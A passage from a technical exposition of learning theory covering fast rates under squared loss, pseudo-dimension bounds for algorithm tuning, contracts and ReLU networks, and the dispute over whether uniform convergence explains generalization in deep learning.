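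The original algorithm found f(x) by binary search, and a simple example shows why its proof failed. Suppose 100 binary learners are each wrong on a different 1% of inputs. If the search happens to use, for each input, the one learner that is wrong there, it will be wrong on every input. The corrected algorithm averages all 100 decisions, so one wrong decision changes the forecast by only 0.01.

### Faster rates under squared loss

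Even with noisy labels, ERM with squared loss can need only about d/ε examples, up to logarithms, instead of order 1/ε², if the class is *convex*. A convex class contains every weighted average of its members. Linear functions with bounded weights form a convex class, but clipped linear functions do not.

Let f* have the smallest risk in a convex class F, and let f be any other function in F. Expanding the squares gives

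R(f) − R(f*) = E[(f − f*)²] + 2·E[(f* − y)(f − f*)].

The last term cannot be negative. If it were, moving a small step from f* towards f would lower the risk, and convexity guarantees that this step stays inside F. So

R(f) − R(f*) ≥ E[(f − f*)²].

A function with a small excess risk must therefore be close to f*. Its squared loss then differs little from that of f* on most examples, so we can estimate the difference between their risks precisely from the sample. Let g be the difference between their losses. Since |g| ≤ 2|f − f*|, we have E[g²] ≤ 4·(R(f) − R(f*)).

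Bernstein's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's that takes the variance into account, turns this into a faster rate. If f has excess risk r, the probability that it does at least as well as f* on the sample is at most exp(−3mr/28). Hoeffding's inequality gives only exp(−mr²/2). To make this probability 1% for r = 0.01, Bernstein's inequality needs 4,299 examples and Hoeffding's needs 92,104. Using a cover to extend the argument to a convex class of pseudo-dimension d gives a sample size of order

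(1/ε)·( d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ) ).

Wee Sun Lee, Peter Bartlett and Robert Williamson proved a bound of this kind in 1998, and *Neural Network Learning* has a chapter on convex classes.

For richer classes, Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2004), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, obtain optimal rates by measuring the complexity of only the part of the class close to f*. For linear functions with d coefficients, the part within mean squared distance r of f* has Rademacher complexity of order √(dr/m). Setting this complexity equal to r gives r = d/m, which is roughly ERM's excess risk. If the fat-shattering dimension instead grows like γ⁻ᵖ with p < 2, the complexity comes from the part of Dudley's integral below √r, and solving the same equation gives a sample size of order ε^−(1+p/2), up to logarithms. For non-decreasing functions, which form a convex class with p = 1, this is ε^−1.5 instead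 of ε⁻².

Without convexity the faster rate can disappear, even for a class with two functions. Let F contain only the constants 0 and 1, and let y be 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The risks of the two constants are 0.51 and 0.49, so choosing the wrong one raises the risk by only 0.02, although they are as far apart as two forecasts can be. ERM picks the more common label in the sample. It needs about 13,500 examples to choose the better constant with 99% probability, and no other proper learner can do better when either label may be the more common one. In general, if the two risks differ by 2ε, choosing the better constant is equivalent to detecting which way a coin is biased when the bias is ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses.

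Now add all the constants in between, which makes the class convex. ERM forecasts the average label ȳ, and its excess risk is (ȳ − 0.51)². By Hoeffding's inequality, 265 examples keep this below 0.01 with 99% probability. If we only want to compete with the original two functions, we don't need any data, because the constant ½ has a risk of ¼. The slow rate comes from having to choose between two functions that are equally bad in different ways. (When F contains the true conditional mean of y, the excess risk equals E[(f − f*)²] exactly, as in the rain example, so the fast rate does not need convexity.)

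Convexity does not help in the same way under absolute loss. For labels of 0 and 1, the risk of a constant forecast is linear in the forecast between 0 and 1. The best constant is therefore still either 0 or 1, and choosing between them again requires detecting a small bias.

An improper learner can recover the fast rate for a finite class that is not convex. In 2007 Jean-Yves Audibert proposed running ERM twice, first over the class and then over the line segments that connect the function chosen in the first run to every other function in the class. For a class of M functions, the excess risk is of order (ln M)/m. In the two-function example, the second run searches all the constants from 0 to 1.

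Even for convex classes, ERM is not always the best learner under squared loss. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) cites a result of Tomas Vaškevičius and Nikita Zhivotovskiy on linear regression with d coefficients and bounded data and weights. For some distributions, ERM has an excess risk of order d^{1.5}/m, whereas a learner that may output non-linear functions achieves d/m. The weights in their example are large enough for predictions to fall far outside the range of the labels, so the result does not contradict the bound for functions in [0,1].

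## Pseudo-dimension bounds for algorithm tuning, contracts and neural networks

To apply the pseudo-dimension bound to a class of functions, we need an upper bound on the class's pseudo-dimension. When the functions have real parameters, we can often get one by counting regions of the parameter space.

### Counting regions

If a function class with parameter ρ pseudo-shatters N inputs, then varying ρ while the inputs and their thresholds stay fixed must produce all 2^N patterns of outputs above and below the thresholds. The parameter space divides into regions within which the pattern is constant, so there must be at least 2^N regions. If the number of regions grows only polynomially with N, this is impossible for large N. The largest N for which 2^N is at most the number of regions is therefore an upper bound on the pseudo-dimension.

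Gupta and Roughgarden give the example of the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits into a limited capacity. A greedy algorithm ranks the items by a score and packs each one in turn if it still fits. If the score is value/size^ρ, then ρ = 0 ranks items by value alone and ρ = 1 ranks them by value per unit of size. We want to choose ρ using a sample of past problems. Define the loss on each problem as the share of the total value that the algorithm leaves unpacked.

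Any two items swap order at most once as ρ increases. For example, an item of value 10 and size 8 ranks above one of value 6 and size 3 until ρ reaches ln(10/6)/ln(8/3) ≈ 0.52, and below it afterwards. Fifty items form 1,225 pairs, so the ranking changes at most 1,225 times. The cost on each problem is therefore piecewise constant in ρ, with at most K = 1,226 pieces.

Together, N problems have at most N(K − 1) changes, which divide the line into at most N(K − 1) + 1 intervals. All N costs are constant on each interval, so shattering requires

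2^N ≤ 1,225·N + 1.

The inequality holds at N = 14, since 16,384 ≤ 17,151, but fails at N = 15, since 32,768 > 18,376. The pseudo-dimension is therefore at most 14.

A bound that uses only K cannot be much smaller. Suppose the cost on the i-th problem is the i-th binary digit of ρ, for ρ between 0 and 1. This cost has 2ⁱ pieces, so the first ten problems have at most 1,024 pieces each, and together their costs produce every pattern of ten binary digits. Without a limit on K, one parameter can give an infinite pseudo-dimension. One example is the family sin(ax) with parameter a, where sin(ax) crosses a threshold more often as a varies when x is larger.

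With d = 14, the standard bound requires about 2.4 million problems to bring every average cost within 0.05 of its expectation with probability 99%. We can do much better by using the count directly. The proof of the standard bound needed a cover because a class can take infinitely many combinations of values on 2m inputs. Here there are at most 2,450m + 1 combinations, so we can apply the union bound to them without a cover. The probability of failure is then at most

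4·(2,450m + 1)·exp(−ε²m/8),

which falls to 0.01 at about 80,300 problems when ε = 0.05. ERM then finds a ρ whose expected cost is within 0.1 of the best.

### Algorithms as functions to learn

Gupta and Roughgarden introduced this way of choosing algorithms in 2015. Each example is a whole problem drawn from an unknown distribution, and each function gives the cost of one algorithm. Before their work, researchers had used the pseudo-dimension almost exclusively to analyse classes of prediction functions. There was a clear practical need for such a method, since the manual for CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, describes 135 parameters and tells users that they may need to experiment.

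Their theorem covers greedy algorithms that assign n objects one at a time, in an order set by a one-parameter score. If the scores of any two objects tie for at most κ parameter values, and each object can take on at most β different sets of attributes during a run, the pseudo-dimension is O(log(κβn)). For example, an algorithm that selects vertices of a graph so that no two are neighbours can score each vertex by its weight and its number of remaining neighbours, an attribute that changes as other vertices drop out. With 50 vertices, κ = 1 and β = 50, their count gives at most (2,500N)² + 1 parameter intervals for N graphs, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 32.

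Trying a fixed grid of parameter values would not give the same guarantee, because two greedy algorithms with almost equal values of ρ can behave completely differently on the same problem. Testing one value of ρ from each interval runs ERM exactly. In the knapsack example, 80,300 problems give up to 98 million intervals. Crossing from one interval to the next changes the ranking in only one problem, so we just have to solve that one again.

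The bound on the pseudo-dimension depends on the logarithm of the number of intervals, so it can be useful even when that number is exponentially large. Balcan and Sharma tune the rule that a decision-tree algorithm uses to choose its splits. Each of the t splits can depend on the parameters in a new way, so the number of possibilities multiplies with each split, and Balcan and Sharma's bound on the number of critical parameter values is exponential in t·ln t. The resulting bound on the pseudo-dimension grows only like t·ln t if the other quantities are fixed.

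### Several parameters

With p parameters, the boundaries between regions are surfaces instead of points. A bound that goes back to Hugh Warren (1968) limits how finely polynomials can divide the space. If M ≥ p polynomials in p variables have degree at most Δ, they have at most

2·(2eMΔ/p)^p

different patterns of positive and non-positive signs. Suppose the signs of M such polynomials determine whether the cost on one problem is above its threshold. Shattering N problems then requires 2^N ≤ 2·(2eNMΔ/p)^p, which makes the pseudo-dimension O(p·log(MΔ)). With three parameters and 1,000 polynomials of degree 2 for each problem, it is at most 53.

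Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum developed this count into a general method. It applies whenever a procedure that uses only arithmetic and if-statements can decide whether the cost is above a threshold. Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Provable Data-driven Projection Method for Quadratic Programming*, use it to analyse the learning of a matrix that reduces large quadratic optimisation problems to a few variables. For a linear problem, a procedure can check the corners of the feasible region one by one, because at least one of them is an optimal solution. A quadratic problem may have its solution anywhere in the region, so their procedure searches over the sets of constraints that could hold with equality at the solution. The proof only requires that this procedure exists, so a faster solver can be used in practice.

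Tuning is harder to analyse when the parameter affects the cost only through training. Let x be a whole dataset, α a vector of p hyperparameters, such as penalties on large weights, and θ the d weights that training chooses. The loss is then

ℓ_α(x) = min_θ f(x, α, θ).

Even if f is a polynomial, optimising it over θ may not give a polynomial. In an example from Balcan, Nguyen and Sharma (2025), *Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks*, the maximum of wα − w³/3 over w ≥ 0 is (2/3)·α^{3/2}. For a single hyperparameter, they count the jumps and local maxima of the optimised function, so they don't need a formula for it. The function can rise above a threshold and fall below it again only by passing a local maximum or jumping, so this count limits the number of intervals on which it is above the threshold.

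Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, treat any number of hyperparameters. They use the fact that the minimum over θ is at least τ exactly when f is at least τ for every θ. Algebraic elimination turns this into polynomial conditions on α alone. The number and degree of these polynomials can grow exponentially with d, which becomes a factor of d in the dimension after taking logarithms. Suppose M boundary polynomials divide the space of α and θ into regions, f is one of T polynomials on each region, and all degrees are at most Δ. The upper bound on the pseudo-dimension is the sum of three terms, and for each term some class comes close to it:

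| Source of complexity | Term in the upper bound | Lower bound for some class |
|---|---|---|
| Number of polynomial pieces | p·log T | p·log T |
| Number of boundaries | pd·log(M + d) | pd·log(1 + M/d) |
| Degree | pd·log Δ | pd·log Δ |

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen had proved the lower bound in the last row earlier in 2026. The corresponding term in their upper bound was p²d·log Δ. If separate validation data determine the loss, the factor d in the new upper bound becomes d². The lower bounds in the table do not cover this case.

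These sample sizes are hard to reach in practice because each example is a whole dataset. For a model with a thousand weights and one hyperparameter, taking d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 gives d/ε² = 100,000 datasets, before constants and logarithms. The lower bounds show that the pseudo-dimension d can be this large, but a class with large d may still be learnable from far fewer examples.

For particular models, the dimension may depend on a smaller quantity than these general ones. *Provably tuning the ElasticNet across instances* shows that about p²/ε² datasets, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to tune linear regression with L1 and L2 penalties and p features. Random splits of one dataset into training and validation parts also count as independent examples, so the same bound limits how many splits cross-validation needs. The guarantee then covers only further splits of that dataset.

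### Contracts

A company that hires a worker often sees only the result, not the effort. In *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024) ask how many past workers the company has to study to choose a good contract. Each example is a worker with n possible actions, and each action has a cost and a probability for each outcome. A *linear* contract pays the worker a fixed share α of the company's reward.

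Suppose a company pays a worker a share α of what the worker earns for it, and the worker can either do nothing or spend 0.2 on effort that earns 0.8 on average. The worker makes the effort when 0.8α ≥ 0.2, or α ≥ 0.25. The company's profit is 0 for α below 0.25, jumps to 0.6 at 0.25, and then falls as 0.8(1 − α). With n actions, the profit has at most n − 1 jumps and never rises between them, so it crosses any threshold at most 2n − 1 times. For n = 10, shattering N workers requires 2^N ≤ 19N + 1, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 7. In general it is of order log n.

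A grid works here, unlike for greedy algorithms. Rounding α up to the next multiple of 0.05 does not lower the company's expected reward, because a larger share never makes the worker choose an action with a lower expected reward. If rewards are at most 1, the company therefore loses at most 0.05 of profit. This leaves only 21 contracts, and by Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, 1,669 workers are enough to estimate the profit of every contract to within 0.05 with probability 99%. The contract with the highest average profit is then within 0.15 of the best linear contract, however many actions the workers have.

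Contracts that set a separate payment for each of q outcomes need more examples. Up to logarithmic factors in q and 1/ε, the results are:

| Contracts | Pseudo-dimension | Sample complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | log n | ln(1/δ)/ε² |
| Separate payments between 0 and 1 | q·log n | (q + ln(1/δ))/ε² |
| Separate payments without a limit | q·log n | Infinite |

The last two rows have the same pseudo-dimension, but Dütting and colleagues prove that no learner succeeds with a finite sample in the last case. The standard bound assumes that values lie in a fixed range, so it does not apply when unlimited payments can cause unlimited losses.

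### Neural networks

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. To bound the pseudo-dimension, we fix N inputs and their thresholds and let the weights vary. The signs of the sums in the first layer divide the space of weights into regions. Within each region, every first-layer unit is either on or off for each of the N inputs, so each sum in the second layer is a single polynomial of degree 2 in the weights. The signs of these polynomials divide the regions further, and the sums in the i-th layer have degree i. Warren's bound limits how many parts each layer can divide a region into, and multiplying these limits across layers bounds the total number of regions. Subtracting a threshold from the final output doesn't change its degree, so the same count applies to the pseudo-dimension.

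In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) used this argument to show that a ReLU network with W weights, including the constants, and L layers has pseudo-dimension at most of order WL·log W. They also constructed networks with dimension of order WL·log(W/L), so the gap between the two bounds is small. These networks store a table of zeros and ones in the binary digits of a large share of their weights. One part of the input selects a weight, another selects a digit, and successive layers extract the digits in blocks. Deeper networks can extract more digits from each weight, so the dimension grows with L.

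The bound is already large for a small network. Suppose the forecaster feeds ten measurements into five hidden units and one output, which takes 61 weights. The number of regions for N days is at most

4·(0.494·N)^55·(0.178·N)^61,

which is at least 2^N only up to N = 939. With d = 939 and outputs clipped to [0,1], the bound for squared loss from the proof by covers requires about 90 million examples for an excess risk of 0.1 with δ = 0.05. If the computer stores each weight in 32 bits, the finite-class formula requires only 271,343 examples, or about 743 years of daily records.

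A network for images of 28 × 28 pixels, with four hidden layers of 1,024 units and one output, has 3,953,665 weights. The formula of Bartlett and colleagues bounds its pseudo-dimension by about 279 million. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. For that many examples and 32-bit weights, the finite-class formula guarantees that average losses are within 27 of their expectations. This guarantee is uninformative because losses lie between 0 and 1, so the difference can never exceed 1. Reducing the bound from 27 to 0.05 would take 17.5 billion images.

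Better constants would not solve the problem. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that networks used in practice can reach an empirical risk of 0 on random labels, even though they then do no better than guessing on new images. A bound that covers the whole class and every distribution must allow for this gap.

### The dispute over uniform convergence

The same networks predict well on new images when they are trained on real labels. One explanation applies uniform convergence only to the functions that training reaches. These functions may have small weights, for example, and norm-based bounds like the one for linear functions do not depend on the number of weights.

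Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds on MNIST with networks of depth 5 and width 1,024, trained on one example at a time. As the number m of training examples grew, the test error fell like m^−0.43, but the weights moved further from their starting values and the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

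They also used a linear classifier to prove that restricting the class can fail completely. Each input has a short part 2y·u, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, and a long part of D coordinates of Gaussian noise with expected squared length 32. Starting from zero, gradient descent adds up the m training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The resulting weights are 2m·u on the short part and the sum of the noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, on the long part.

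The classifier's output times the true label is positive when the answer is correct. The short part always contributes 4 to this product. On a new input, the noise adds a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 32·√(m/D). For D = 1,000m this standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier is wrong on about 0.004% of new inputs. On a training input, the noise matches its own copy in the weights and adds about 32, for a total of about 36. If we reverse the noise in every training input, the total becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every reversed input wrong.

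Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed sample is as likely as the original. Any set of samples with probability at least ¾ therefore contains some sample together with its reversal. The classifier trained on the original has almost no risk, but its empirical risk on the reversal is 1. A uniform convergence bound must therefore allow a gap of almost 1 between risk and empirical risk, even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces and whose risk is tiny.

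However, the proof for ERM needs R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + ε for every f, and this gap doesn't violate that inequality because R̂ is far above R. In the restricted class the inequality holds trivially, since every risk is below ε. That doesn't explain why the classifier works, because we must know that the risks are small before we can define the class. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem concerns two-sided bounds, but argue that existing techniques are all two-sided in effect. They also exclude training with an explicit penalty on the weights.

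The failure also occurs in neural networks. In another of their experiments, a network with 100,000 hidden units learned to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the sample grew, but when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point.

None of this contradicts the theorem that worst-case learning requires uniform convergence. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, that theorem is about learning under every distribution, while the generalization puzzle is about one algorithm on one distribution.

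Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (*In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, 2019) reply that we can apply uniform convergence to a simpler substitute for the trained classifier, as long as we bound the difference in risk separately. In the linear example, removing the noise weights leaves a classifier that is always right and comes from a class with few parameters. The trained classifier disagrees with it on only 0.004% of new inputs. In general, the difficulty is finding a suitable substitute and showing that it is close to the trained classifier.

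Another reply keeps the trained function but considers only functions that fit the sample exactly. This removes the functions with a large empirical risk that caused the failure. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) gives a linear regression problem in which uniform convergence over exact fits with small weights shows that the risk approaches its minimum, while ordinary uniform convergence cannot. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends this to a broad family of linear problems with Gaussian data, and *Optimistic Rates* (2021) extends it to predictors that do not fit the sample exactly. Applying the approach to deep networks remained open.

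More recent work often studies the training procedure directly. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) does so for deep classifiers. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) instead studies the probability that randomly drawn weights do well on new data, given that they fit the training data.

Uniform convergence can still be useful in such proofs, but it is applied to a different class. *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (2026) obtains a nearly optimal rate for a network with one hidden layer. The proof shows that, for all pairs of inputs at once, the fraction of hidden units that are on for both inputs before training is close to its expectation. This helps to control how the network changes during training. The sample here is the set of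 hidden units, with their random starting weights, so a wider network gives a larger sample.
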